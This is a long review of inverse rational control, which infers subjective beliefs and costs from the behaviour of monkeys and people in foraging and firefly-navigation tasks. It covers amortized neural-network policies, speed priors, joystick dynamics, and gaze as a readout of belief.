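| Disappearance rate, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 | −23% |
| Disappearance rate, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 | +24% |
| Resting reward | 0.05 | 0.0360 | −28% |
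| Travel cost | 0.2 | 0.2080 | +4% |
| Press cost | 0.3 | 0.4424 | +47% |

The paper calls the discrepancy small and attributes it to limited data. But this agent assumed the task's true refill rates, so a researcher who trusted the estimates would wrongly conclude that it overestimates those rates by about a quarter.

The errors in the refill rate and the press cost probably compensate for each other. In the single-box example, the higher refill rate alone would make the agent open the box every 8 steps instead of every 10, and the higher press cost alone would make it wait 14 steps. With both errors, it opens the box every 11 steps, almost as often as the real agent. Wu and colleagues noticed the same compensation in the version with color cues, where a higher press cost offsets more optimistic expectations about food.

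This trade-off extends to much larger differences between agents. An agent that assumes a refill rate of 0.2 and has a press cost of 0.65 opens the box every 10 steps, as does the agent with the right rate and a cost of 0.3. A color cue does little to tell them apart. If the reddest color appears once, three steps after an opening, the agent with the right rate opens the box immediately and the other opens it a step later. If the bluest color appears instead, nine steps after an opening, the agent with the right rate opens the box at step 17 and the other at step 16.

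Offering the agents an alternative would help more. The agent with the right rate expects to gain 0.033 per step from the box, while the one with the high press cost expects only 0.021. If another place gave a steady reward of 0.025 per step, only the agent with the high press cost would go there. The resting place in Wu and colleagues' task is such an alternative, but the researcher doesn't know what resting is worth to the agent and has to fit that too.

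The likelihood is exactly flat along one direction in the parameter space, as it was for the costs of reaching, because rescaling all rewards and costs together with the temperature doesn't change the policy. Wu and colleagues therefore fix the value of food at 1. They don't search systematically for other flat directions, and their plots show the likelihood only across the two main directions in which the estimates moved during fitting. The final estimates lie near the peak, but these plots wouldn't show a long ridge in some other direction. Each paper also shows the fit to just one dataset, which it calls typical, so we can't tell whether the fit overestimated the press cost by chance or would do so regularly.

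As a further check, Wu and colleagues simulated a new agent with the fitted parameters. It chose actions about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and left similar intervals between presses. We would expect these similarities if the errors in the parameters cancel, so they aren't strong evidence that the individual parameters are right. The inferred beliefs also correlated strongly with the original agent's beliefs, but a correlation can be high even if one set of beliefs is consistently more optimistic than the other.

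### Looking for the beliefs in neural activity

A recording of the brain might distinguish two sets of parameters even if they predict the same behavior. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) presents a framework for this. It covers how neural activity represents the inferred beliefs (encoding), transforms them over time (recoding), and turns them into actions (decoding).

After fitting θ to an animal's behavior and calculating its belief at every moment, a researcher can look for a weighted sum of neural activity that follows this belief. Finding one is weak evidence that the neurons encode the belief, because many neurons change their activity gradually after a press, and some combination of neurons in a large enough population will fit almost any smooth curve. A more demanding test is whether the sum also changes correctly on other data, for example whether a red cue raises it by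 as much as Bayes' rule would under the fitted θ, and whether it predicts what the animal does next.

Neural data could help distinguish the two agents that both open the box every 10 steps. Five steps after an opening, belief has reached 64 percent of its level at the next opening for the agent with the right refill rate, and 76 percent for the agent that believes in fast refills. Rescaling the neural signal can't remove this difference, so the signal's time course would favor one refill rate over the other. Once the refill rate was settled, the 10-step interval would determine the press cost, to between about 0.62 and 0.67 for the agent that believes in fast refills. Baylor College of Medicine quotes Pitkow as saying more generally that parallel dynamics in the modeled thoughts and in the brain would give researchers confidence in the model.

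To test this, Pitkow's group used an artificial neural network in place of a brain. Pitkow describes how they trained it on a generalized version of the foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behavior, and then recovered the neural properties that implemented those beliefs. The method found the network's internal model and rewards. It also found that the network's activity followed the model's dynamics, with each new belief depending only on the previous one and the latest input. An artificial network is useful for this test because researchers can record every unit. But the method's success on a network trained for the task doesn't show whether animals' brains work this way.

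Even a close match in a real brain would not show that the brain applies Bayes' rule to an explicit model of the boxes. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* describes a network that was trained only to estimate future reward, yet with enough capacity, its activity came to contain information about beliefs. On one reading, this result is encouraging because it suggests that systems that learn from rewards tend to develop something like beliefs.

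### Monkeys at the boxes

Later animal studies adopted the foraging task more than the fitting method. Kumar, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Belief dynamics extraction*, analyzed the behavior of a macaque that moved freely between two boxes, where food became available after random intervals averaging 10 or 30 seconds. They were concerned that a mismatch between the model agent and the animal could bias their conclusions, so they described the monkey's behavior as a sequence of hidden states with no meaning assigned in advance, instead of fitting a POMDP. They let the monkey's actions influence the transitions between these states, as actions influence beliefs.

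They first tried this on a simulated, nearly optimal forager whose beliefs they knew, and found that the hidden states corresponded to groups of beliefs. Some of the macaque's states looked like waiting expectantly for food, and the states associated with one box fit guarding behavior visible on video. This kind of model can reveal a pattern the researcher didn't think of, but it doesn't provide a press cost or an assumed refill rate.

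*Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, 2024) describes two monkeys that pressed buttons for food on boxes 120 centimeters apart. Food stayed available once it had appeared. If a monkey waited more than 8 seconds and got nothing, its next wait was 42 percent longer than after a rewarded press, and it was also more likely to switch boxes. After a reward, the monkeys switched less than 2 percent of the time. In Wu and colleagues' model, the agent's assumptions are fixed and its belief that a box holds food is zero after any press, so the outcome shouldn't affect how long it waits next. But the refill rates in this experiment changed without warning, and the monkeys were probably still learning them. An inverse rational control model of these animals would have to treat the refill rates as part of the hidden state.

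Shahidi and colleagues also recorded from the prefrontal cortex and found a compressed representation of how long the monkey had waited and what share of recent rewards had come from the current box. This representation predicted the monkey's next choice better than the true values of these variables did. The result supports the general idea that subjective quantities in the brain guide foraging, although the researchers chose the variables rather than deriving them from a fitted model.

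*Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* (Alefantis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the original task so far, with color cues of varying reliability. Three monkeys foraged among three patches, and all favored the better patches more when the cues were reliable. For one monkey, the correlation between a patch's quality and its share of presses rose from 0.20 to 0.72.

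At the fastest patch, where food took 7 seconds on average to become available, another monkey's median interval between presses was only 1.3 seconds. A press that soon after the last one yields food about 17 percent of the time. The monkey may have found pressing nearly effortless, or it may have thought that food returned faster than it did, the same ambiguity as in the simulations. The experimenters then made the waits for food more regular, so that each premature press set the monkey back, and changed the cue to show how much of the current wait had passed. The median interval between presses rose to 10.5 seconds. Alefantis and colleagues didn't fit a POMDP to any of this behavior, but they propose doing so to separate what the monkeys learn during a session from stable differences between them.

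## One neural-network policy for a whole family of internal models

Wu and colleagues could list every combination of a forager's belief levels, but navigation involves far too many to list. In the firefly task, which neuroscientists use with people and monkeys, a target (the "firefly") blinks briefly on the ground of a virtual world. The agent then steers toward the remembered spot by controlling its forward and turning speeds, and it gets a reward if it stops close enough. The ground's texture shows how fast the agent is moving, but the texture elements vanish too quickly to serve as landmarks. The agent therefore has to work out its position by adding up its movements, and errors accumulate.

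Suppose the agent tracks its position in two dimensions, its heading and its two speeds. A Gaussian belief about these five quantities consists of 5 means and 15 variances and covariances. With ten levels for each of these 20 numbers, there would be 10²⁰ possible beliefs, compared with about 300 combinations in the foraging example.

A neural network can learn a good policy for continuous beliefs by practicing in simulation, but each candidate θ would need its own network. Moon, Do and colleagues (2022) say in *Speeding up Inference with User Simulators through Policy Modulation* that training one simulated computer user takes several hours to a few days. At five hours each, training networks for 1,000 candidates one after another would take about seven months. The same problem arises outside navigation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an established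 approach to inverse optimal control that also solves the full control problem at every step of the parameter search.

### Practice in many different worlds

Kwon and colleagues solve the agent's problem only once, by training two networks together that both take the parameters θ as an additional input. The actor receives a belief and θ and returns an action. The critic receives the same inputs plus an action, and estimates Q(b, a; θ), the discounted reward that an agent with these parameters can expect after taking that action.

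In the effort example from the first section, the best fraction of the gap to close depends on the effort cost c. An ordinary network would learn this fraction for a single c, while an actor that receives both the gap and c has to learn how the fraction changes with c. It can then give an action for c = 3.7 without having practiced with exactly that value, provided that it has practiced with similar ones.

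At the start of each practice episode, the program draws a new θ and puts the agent in a world that works the way θ describes. The actor chooses an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a reward. The program uses the reward to improve the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor toward actions the critic rates higher. It also draws a noisy observation and updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, b′ = f(b, a, o′; θ). The agent learns only how to choose actions, because θ determines the filter. Both networks are small, with 128 units per hidden layer, and learn from random batches of 64 past steps drawn from a memory that holds a million.

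The agent's assumptions are always correct during practice and become wrong only when the researcher moves the agent to the real task, which follows the true parameters φ.

### Guessing what the agent saw

After training, the researcher holds the networks fixed and searches for the θ that best explains an animal's behavior. The animal's observations and beliefs are unrecorded, so Kwon and colleagues use Monte Carlo expectation-maximization. Like Wu and colleagues' algorithm, it alternates between two steps, but it draws random samples of the hidden variables instead of computing a probability for every belief level.

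For the current guess at θ, the researcher needs sequences of observations that fit both the states and the actions. For example, suppose an agent tracking a dot has a gain of 0.39, perceptual noise of 2 and motor noise of 1. It expects the dot at 10, the dot is at 10, and the cursor lands at 12. Based on the dot's position alone, the agent's observation should lie around 10, with a standard deviation of 2. But an agent that moved the cursor that far right probably saw the dot to the right of 10. Based on both the dot and the cursor, the observation should lie around 11.9, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

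The second step changes θ to make the complete story more probable. Apart from a term for the starting point, the log probability of the states, observations, beliefs and actions is

Σₜ [ln T(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁; φ) + ln O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + ln p(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ; θ)]

The first term depends only on the true parameters, which the researcher knows. Kwon and colleagues also drop the third, because the Kalman filter leaves nothing to chance once the observation is given. The new estimate of θ is therefore the one that maximizes

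Σₗ Σₜ [ln O(oₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ⁽ˡ⁾; θ)]

where l numbers the samples. The observation term is largest when the sampled observations are about as noisy as θ implies. In the example, their average squared distance from the dot is 6.25, so this term on its own would raise the estimate of perceptual noise from 2 to 2.5. The policy term is large when an agent with these parameters and this belief would have done what the animal did. An optimal actor returns only one action per belief, so the calculation needs some random spread around that action. Otherwise the slightest deviation would make the recording impossible.

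An early version of Kwon and colleagues' paper, from 2019, assumed that the agent received the most probable observation at every step, rather than sampling observations. In the dot example, the most probable observation is the dot's true position. This is much faster than sampling, but the fitted agent's estimate lags behind the dot without jittering. For an agent with perceptual noise of 2 and the right model, the jitter has a standard deviation of about 1, and the fit would have to attribute all of it to the hand. Sampling the observations is the main improvement in the 2020 method. The early version did include error bars, based on how sharply the trajectory likelihood peaks.

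### Parameters that act through the belief

Kwon and colleagues drop the third term because, they write, it doesn't depend on θ when evaluated on the sampled beliefs. This is easy to misread as meaning that the sampled beliefs can stay fixed while θ changes, but a program that kept them fixed could not learn some of the parameters.

In the dot example without effort, the assumed step size q affects behavior only through the Kalman gain, and therefore through the belief. The agent aims the cursor at its estimate whatever q is, and q does not affect how noisy its observations are, so q appears in neither of the two remaining terms. If the beliefs were held fixed, the objective would not depend on q, and the fit would return whatever value it started from.

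The solution is to hold only the sampled observations fixed and recompute the beliefs for every new θ. If the agent expects the dot at 10 and observes it at 13, its estimate moves to 11.2 if it assumes steps of 1, and to 11.9 if it assumes steps of 2. A cursor that lands at 12 then favors the larger step size. The gradient of the policy term needs a part for each route:

d ln π / dθ = ∂ ln π / ∂θ + (∂ ln π / ∂bₜ) (dbₜ / dθ)

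The first part describes how an agent with the same belief would decide differently, and the second how it would come to believe something else. Different parameters use different routes:

| Parameter | Changes the observations | Changes the belief | Changes the action for a given belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual noise | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Assumed dynamics | No | Yes | Often |
| Effort cost | No | No | Yes |

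Perceptual noise acts in all three ways partly because Kwon and colleagues assume that the agent knows how noisy its senses are. More noise makes the observations more variable, which increases the cursor's jitter, but it also makes the agent trust them less, which reduces the jitter.

### 500 simulated fireflies

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in the firefly task. They used 500 trajectories, one per firefly, each with about 5 to 15 time steps, and drew 50 samples of the hidden observations. The estimates were close to the true values for all the parameters. In an appendix, they show that with more trajectories, the estimated likelihood surface becomes smoother and its peak moves closer to the true parameters. They consider 500 trajectories realistic, since subjects in these experiments repeat the task hundreds of times.

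As in the foraging papers, the plots of the likelihood surface cover only two parameters at a time and could miss a ridge. The appendix shows that more data help, but it doesn't give the typical error in each parameter after, say, 100 or 300 trials, which is what an experimenter would most like to know.

The reviewers of Kwon and colleagues' paper liked the idea more than the experiments, which the meta-review named as the paper's one important weakness. One reviewer called it "clever and elegant" to solve the agent's problem just once, but doubted that the method could work with the small datasets common in neuroscience. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with a simpler Bayesian model that other researchers had already fitted to the firefly task. Kwon and colleagues replied that recovering the simpler model would be more a sanity check than a serious comparison. That seems right for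 simulated data, but on real data the comparison would have shown whether the extra parameters improve predictions. Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, later applied the method to monkeys, and Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, applied it to people.

### A slightly wrong policy and a very wrong cost

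The method treats the actor's output as the best possible action for every θ. A trained network only approximates that action, and may do so better for some values of θ than for others, but even a small shortfall can matter a great deal.

Suppose a person with an effort cost of 4 follows a dot they can see perfectly. Their best policy closes 39 percent of the gap at each step. If the network's movements are 10 percent too small for all effort costs near this value, it closes only 35 percent of the gap at a cost of 4. The researcher looks for the cost at which the network closes 39 percent, as the person does. This happens at a cost of 3.0, where the best policy would close 43 percent. The estimate is therefore 25 percent too low, and more data would make the researcher more confident in it without correcting the error.

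This problem would be hard to notice during training, which rewards good performance. Closing 35 percent of the gap instead of 39 raises the agent's total cost by only 0.7 percent, because the total changes very little near the best policy. Random variation between practice episodes could easily hide a difference that small. The problem would still affect the fit, which depends on the exact movements.

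Parameter recovery can't reveal the problem either if the simulated agents use the same network as the fit. In the example, an agent with an effort cost of 4 would then close 35 percent of the gap, and the fit would correctly return 4. One reviewer complained that the paper gave too few details about its simulated agents, but the agents probably acted with the trained network. If so, the close match between true and estimated parameters shows that the search works but is only weak evidence of the policy's quality.

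The policy may also work worst for agents with mistaken assumptions, the ones that interest researchers most, because they train in a world that fits those assumptions but act in one that doesn't. For example, when the dot tracker assumes steps of 0.5 but they are really 1, observations more than three of its expected standard deviations from its prediction occur about four times as often in the real task as in training. In navigation, such observations could lead to beliefs that the actor rarely encountered during training. Including some training in mismatched worlds might help, as long as the rewards still reflect what the agent assumes.

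One can check the shared network directly by training separate networks for a few fixed values of θ and comparing their behavior with its own. Moon and colleagues did this in their study of people pointing at and clicking on targets with a mouse. Their shared network also receives the parameters as input, but it uses them to adjust its hidden layers. They expected this to make the network more adaptable than adding the parameters to the other inputs would. Fitting took less than a thousandth of the computation that earlier methods needed.

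Moon and colleagues also measured some of the fitted quantities independently in 20 people, a check that simulations can't provide. The fitted precision of speed perception explained 50 percent of the variance in the measured values, and the fitted precision of click timing explained 61 percent. They don't claim success for the third quantity, motor noise. This matches the experience with tracking, where motor noise was hard to separate from other things that make movements slow or variable. The results are moderate, but they show that an amortized policy can recover real differences between people.

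### Assumptions that the network inherits

The extended Kalman filter limits each belief to a single Gaussian, as in the linearized methods. This is probably adequate for one firefly that the agent has just seen. Kwon and colleagues also tried particle filters, which use many sample positions to represent a belief of any shape, and found the Gaussian approximation reasonable in this task. The actor could in principle use a richer belief, but the researcher would have to choose its form before training.

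The policy term also requires a record of the actions. A joystick provides one, because its position is the action, but video of a freely walking animal doesn't. The linearized methods can average over unknown actions, whereas Kwon and colleagues' objective requires them to be known.

The most important assumption is that the animal belongs to the family. If the animal gradually forgets where the firefly was but no member of the family forgets, the fit will still return its best set of parameters, perhaps with too much noise in the sense of motion, and the fitted agent may reproduce the animal's stopping points fairly well. The 2019 version of the paper acknowledges that a good fit doesn't prove that the agent is in the model class. Recovering parameters from simulated members of the family can't test this assumption, because those agents are already in the family. A more informative simulation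 would include agents from outside the family, such as one that forgets, and check whether the researcher could tell that they didn't belong.

### Networks that return the parameters directly

Kwon and colleagues amortize the agent's decisions, but the researcher still has to run a new search for every animal. Simulation-based inference can amortize this search too. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, illustrates the method with a simulator of thrown balls. The researcher simulates many throws at different angles and trains a network on the pairs of angle and distance. For any new distance, the network immediately returns a probability distribution over the angles that could have produced it. For 13 meters, the distribution has two peaks, because both a low and a high throw can land at that distance.

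For the firefly task, the researcher would simulate trajectories for many values of θ and train a network to infer θ from them. The simulator generates the agent's private observations, so the researcher doesn't have to sample observations that fit the recorded actions. But the simulator still needs a policy for every θ, so the method would depend on something like Kwon and colleagues' actor, and any errors in the actor would carry over into the estimates. The new network could also give a confident but meaningless estimate for an animal unlike any of the simulated agents.

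The two peaks in the throwing example are a good reason to accept these risks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that many settings of a simulator can produce the same trajectories, which leads to distributions with several peaks. A search that climbs the likelihood finds only one of these peaks. In inverse rational control, the researcher needs to know about all the peaks because a mistaken belief can look like an unusual cost.

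Research on computer users has moved in this direction. Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, trained networks to infer the parameters of people who type, choose from menus or point at targets, because conventional fitting could take days per user. *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing* (2023) adds a second learned policy that chooses experiments for the researcher, favoring those most likely to be informative about a user. This could help when the usual task cannot distinguish between two explanations. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that plan with an internal state. Its trajectory likelihood is a product of policy probabilities, with no observation term. The method therefore avoids the hardest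 part of Kwon and colleagues' problem, but only by leaving out private observations.

Other recent methods share parts of this approach. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) trains one network to infer a simulator's hidden parameters and another to give the best action for any set of them, but its purpose is to choose good designs rather than to explain an animal's behavior. *MAVRL* (2026) amortizes inference over reward functions from several types of human feedback, but it doesn't infer a mistaken model of the world.

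All of these networks become obsolete when the researcher changes the model, for example by letting the agent forget. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for many variants of three families of decision models. Training randomly fixes some parameters and frees others, so the researcher can later choose a variant without retraining. With the same total number of simulations, 32 million, the network's typical errors were at most about 17 percent larger than those of networks trained for one variant each. The distributions for single parameters were very similar, but the joint distributions differed enough that a classifier could often tell them apart. That would be a more serious flaw in inverse rational control, where researchers need the joint distribution to see whether, say, a higher press cost could make up for a faster assumed refill rate. CogFormer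 also can't yet handle dynamic models, so it wouldn't work for a navigating agent whose beliefs carry over from one moment to the next.

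## What navigation experiments show about subjective models

Researchers can learn something about the assumptions monkeys and people bring to the firefly task even without fitting a complete agent. In *Tracking the Mind's Eye* (Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues, 2020), three macaques and five people used a joystick to steer to the vanished target, guided only by the moving texture of the ground. A typical trip took 1.9 seconds for the monkeys and 2.7 seconds for the people, whose targets were slightly farther away.

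After long training, the monkeys were nearly unbiased, traveling 0.92 meters farther for every extra meter of target distance. On a scale that corrects for target difficulty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monkeys scored 0.85 and the people 0.84.

A subject could in principle do this without watching the ground, by learning how long to push the joystick. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (2022) describes a test for this, which changes how much speed a push produces and fits

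log T = w_r log r + w_v log v

where T is the travel time, r the target distance and v the average speed. Someone who adds up their movement should have w_r = 1 and w_v = −1, because time is distance divided by speed. Someone who relies on a learned duration should have a w_v of zero. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues mention that monkeys adapted rapidly to such changes, and that people's stopping points became much more variable without the moving texture. Both findings suggest that subjects do use what they see.

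### A slow-speed prior or a leaky memory

*A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias* (Lakshminarasimhan, 2018) found that people who navigate this way generally travel too far and turn too much. The five people in the 2020 experiment did the same before receiving any feedback. Their stopping distances rose 1.21 times as fast as the target distances, and their turns 1.78 times as fast as the target angles. A person with these averages would travel 4.8 meters for a target 4 meters away, and turn 36 degrees for one 20 degrees to the side.

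People might overshoot because they underestimate their speed, as they would with a prior for slow speeds. Or they might sense their speed correctly but gradually lose track of the distance they've covered, which researchers call leaky integration. Either way, they feel they haven't arrived yet, so they keep going.

The simplest slow-speed prior is a Gaussian centered on zero. The perceived speed is then Kv, with K = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²) as for single judgments, and the person travels 1/K times the target distance. A slope of 1.21 means they perceive 83 percent of their forward speed, and a slope of 1.78 means 56 percent of their turning speed. The squared ratio of noise to prior width is the slope minus 1, so the noise would be 0.46 times the prior width for forward speed and 0.88 times for turning. The slopes can't determine the noise and the width separately.

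*Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* (2024) gives an equation for the leaky alternative. After a distance x, the person's estimate of how far they have gone is

(g/α)(1 − exp(−αx))

where g is the gain on self-motion and α is the leak. With g = 1 and a leak of 0.08 per meter, the overshoot at 4 meters is about the same as with the prior, but the two explanations differ at other distances:

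| Target distance | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance traveled with the leak | 2.2 m (9% too far) | 4.8 m (21% too far) | 8.2 m (36% too far) |
| Distance traveled with the slow-speed prior | 2.4 m (21% too far) | 4.8 m (21% too far) | 7.3 m (21% too far) |

In the 2020 experiment, the overshoot was proportional to the target distance, which fits the prior better.

A leak can also cause undershooting. If the leak is in the remembered distance still to go, the same person would stop after 3.5 meters on the way to a target at 4 meters. *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* applies the leak this way to tasks where people move to a remembered target, because stopping short is the usual error there. So a leak can explain errors in either direction, depending on what the researcher assumes people keep track of.

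Lakshminarasimhan compared the two explanations in a model that assumes people maximize expected reward, given their belief about where they are. The slow-speed prior explained the biases better than the leak did. Lakshminarasimhan concluded that people are limited in this task mainly by how they process visual motion, not by how well they add it up.

Changing the display also provides some evidence for a slow-speed prior. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* (2024) cites experiments in which untrained people relied more on this prior when the ground had fewer moving elements. A prior should have more influence when speed is harder to see, whereas a leak in memory shouldn't depend on how clear the display is. But sparseness could also be a learned cue to speed, as contrast may be for drifting patterns.

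### Undershooting on long trips

The same model predicted that the bias would reverse on long trips, and a further experiment confirmed this. This literature contains few other predictions for new conditions.

The reversal happens because travel makes people less certain of where they are. The last few steps toward the believed target bring them closer to it on average, but also add to their uncertainty. Suppose that a person perceives 90 percent of their speed, and that the variance of their belief about their position is κm³, where m is the distance they think they have traveled. If the target is small and at distance d, they are most likely to hit it if they stop when

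(d − m)(3d − m) = 3κm³

With κ = 0.01 and distances in meters, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.8 meters after 4 meters and 6.4 meters after 16. For a target at 4 meters, the person should stop when they think they have gone 3.8 meters. Because they underestimate their speed, they have really gone 4.2, so they overshoot. For a target at 16 meters, they should stop at a believed 13.7 meters, which is really 15.3, so they undershoot. (If the standard deviation grew only in proportion to distance, both effects would be fixed percentages and the bias would never reverse, at least for a small target.)

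A learned prior could also help explain a reversal. Rothkopf and Hayhoe point to evidence that people in such experiments learn a prior over target distances and use it to navigate. That prior would pull every estimate toward the average distance, so people would overshoot near targets and undershoot distant ones, as the bean bag thrower did. It can't explain the original result on its own, because people should then have undershot the most distant targets. An experimenter could test whether it contributes to the reversal by using two different ranges of distances. With a learned prior, the distance at which the bias reverses should move with the average, while the buildup of uncertainty would leave it about where it was.

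Feedback removed most of the bias in the 2020 experiment. Within 50 trials, the slopes fell from 1.21 to 0.95 for distance and from 1.78 to 1.15 for angle, and they stayed close to these values (1.03 and 1.2) after the feedback stopped. People either gave up the slow-speed prior or learned to stop earlier than felt right, and we can't determine which from their stopping points. Asking them to judge speeds without steering might distinguish the two, since only a change in the prior should affect those judgments. In either case, a fit that treats the subjective model as fixed would return different parameters for the same person before and after the feedback.

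### Mistaken beliefs about a joystick

People also need to know what their joystick does. Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, kept changing this. Their joystick had simulated inertia, which we can write as

τ dv/dt = v_max u − v

where u is the joystick position, v the speed, v_max the top speed and τ the time constant. With τ = 0.6 seconds, a full push brings the person to 81 percent of top speed within a second, so the joystick practically sets the speed. With τ = 3 seconds, they reach only 28 percent, as if they were driving on ice, and the joystick mostly sets the acceleration. The time constant drifted from trial to trial, and nobody received feedback.

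On some trials, participants saw the ground move while their seat stayed still. On others, they sat in darkness on a moving platform, and on the rest they had both cues. In contrast to the earlier overshooting, they tended to stop short, covering on average 88 percent of the target distance with vision alone, 85 percent with both cues and 76 percent in darkness. Stavropoulos and colleagues attribute the greater undershooting in darkness to noisier motion signals, and cite their earlier finding that people undershoot when noise builds up over about 10 seconds.

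Participants also traveled further when τ was large. The correlation between τ and their error in distance was 0.52 in darkness and about 0.36 with vision. To keep travel times similar, the experimenters had set a higher top speed when τ was larger and the joystick more sluggish. In the equation above, a push followed by a full stop covers v_max times the duration of the push, whatever τ is. So anyone who makes the same joystick movements on every trial will go further when τ is large. Participants partly adapted by braking more when the joystick was sluggish, but they hardly did so in darkness.

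To explain this, Stavropoulos and colleagues assumed that each participant combines sensory evidence about τ with a prior. Both are Gaussian in log τ, and the sensory likelihood is centered on the true value. The researchers fitted two parameters for each person and sensory condition: the center of the prior, and λ, the width of the prior divided by the width of the sensory likelihood. The share of weight on the evidence is then λ²/(1 + λ²). The table gives the average fitted λ, and what an agent with that λ would believe about the fastest and slowest joysticks if its prior were centered on 1.8 seconds, the typical value in the experiment:

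| | Darkness | Vision only | Both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Weight on the evidence | 8% | 51% | 39% |
| Belief when τ is 0.6 seconds | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Belief when τ is 3 seconds | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

In darkness, then, people behaved almost as if the joystick never changed.

The program next replayed each person's joystick movements with the believed τ instead of the true one, to find where they thought they had stopped. These believed stopping points no longer depended on the true τ. Stavropoulos and colleagues conclude that people did not adapt fully because they misjudged the time constant. However, the researchers had chosen the parameters to make the believed stopping points as consistent as possible, so the fitting itself accounts for part of this result. They don't report a test on trials or conditions left out of the fit.

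A model that assumes the same τ on every trial fit behavior in darkness about as well as one that estimates τ on each trial, but with vision it would have had to knowingly stop short of the target whenever the joystick was sluggish. A model that carries over its estimate of τ from the last trial with vision didn't explain the errors in darkness. Neither did one that ignores τ and switches from full push to full brake at a certain distance. A prior that changes from trial to trial fit about as well as a fixed one, so we can't tell from the data whether people were still learning.

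Some details don't fully fit a rational agent. Someone who combines cues optimally should give the evidence more weight with both cues than with vision alone, but the fitted weight was lower with both. The center of the prior could also differ between sensory conditions, although the joystick worked the same way in all of them. And the model assumes that people use moving texture only to estimate τ, then work out their path from the joystick alone, whereas an agent with a Kalman filter would keep correcting its speed estimate from what it sees. The fitted λ may therefore partly reflect how well people corrected their speed estimates along the way.

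### Fitting the complete agent

Stavropoulos and colleagues inferred one belief and left out costs. Chen fitted beliefs and costs together by applying the method of Kwon and colleagues to data from monkeys. The 2022 conference abstract calls this the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. The fitted quantities included how noisy the monkey assumes its observations to be and how it values rewards relative to actions.

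Chen reports, without giving a measure of fit, that the best-fitting model captures the monkey's behavior. Chen also reports that the monkey changed how much weight it gave to what it saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly. This makes sense, because a less predictable joystick, like a dot with larger steps, calls for a higher gain. But if the researchers fitted the unexpected trials separately, the result describes how the monkey adapted and doesn't test whether the model could have predicted the change.

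The monkey also valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. That could be a real preference, but the monkey would also do worse on side targets if it found turning tiring or remembered their positions less precisely. The fit can separate these explanations only if the model includes all of them.

Chen and colleagues later compared 14 autistic people with 25 others. They fitted the assumed effect of the joystick and its noise, the noise in visual motion, the initial uncertainty about the target, and the cost of moving the joystick, with separate values for forward movement and turning. The fitted agents reproduced the paths of both groups. Autistic participants took paths that curved more and accelerated faster at the start.

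No single parameter clearly distinguished the groups, because the differences were small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. Chen and colleagues therefore used a linear classifier to find the weighted sum of parameters that best separated the groups. The assumed effect of the joystick on turning had the most weight. The researchers conclude that autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and had lower action costs.

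The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. With 39 people and the eight parameters whose weights Chen and colleagues show, an ordinary linear classifier would separate the group averages by about one standard deviation even if the groups didn't differ at all. They don't report how well their classifier would work on new participants. The two conclusions are also hard to separate, because people will push the joystick further if they underestimate how much it turns them or if they don't mind pushing it. Other participants in this task also turn too far without feedback, so the proposed difference would be one of degree.

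Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt in 2021 that the group was applying the method to worms, mice, monkeys and humans, but couldn't yet compare species because each was doing a different task. The firefly task would be a good place to start comparing them, since monkeys and people do it about equally well. The monkeys' long training would complicate the comparison, though, because people lose most of their bias after a few dozen trials with feedback.

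### Gaze as a readout of belief

All of these methods infer beliefs from steering, so an independent measure of belief would be a valuable check. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found a candidate in eye movements. As subjects steered toward the vanished target, their eyes kept moving roughly as if the target were still visible.

To measure how closely the eyes tracked the unseen target, the researchers calculated where the eyes would point if they stayed on its true location. Their tracking index is the square root of the share of variance in eye position that this prediction explains. The index was 0.73 for monkeys and 0.71 for people just after the target vanished, and fell to 0.35 and 0.18 by the end of the trip. The prediction therefore explained about half of the variance at the start, but only 12 percent for monkeys and 3 percent for people at the end.

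If the eyes follow a belief, their tracking should decline somewhat because the belief itself drifts away from the truth. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* (2022) describes the same pattern in macaques, whose eyes stayed on the right course after the target vanished but deviated more as time passed. The eyes should also be more accurate on trips that end close to the target, and the tracking index at the end was higher on successful trips by 0.19 for monkeys and 0.13 for people. From trip to trip, however, the correlation between eye errors and stopping errors was only 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shuffled trips of similar difficulty.

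Eyes also follow moving scenes by reflex, which could look like tracking, so the monkeys watched replays of the same scenes without the joystick. The index was 0.08 during replays and 0.27 during steering. One monkey showed little difference, perhaps because it was still doing the task mentally. Eye movements also seem to help with the task. When five people had to keep their eyes still, the correlation between target distance and stopping distance fell from 0.71 to 0.49.

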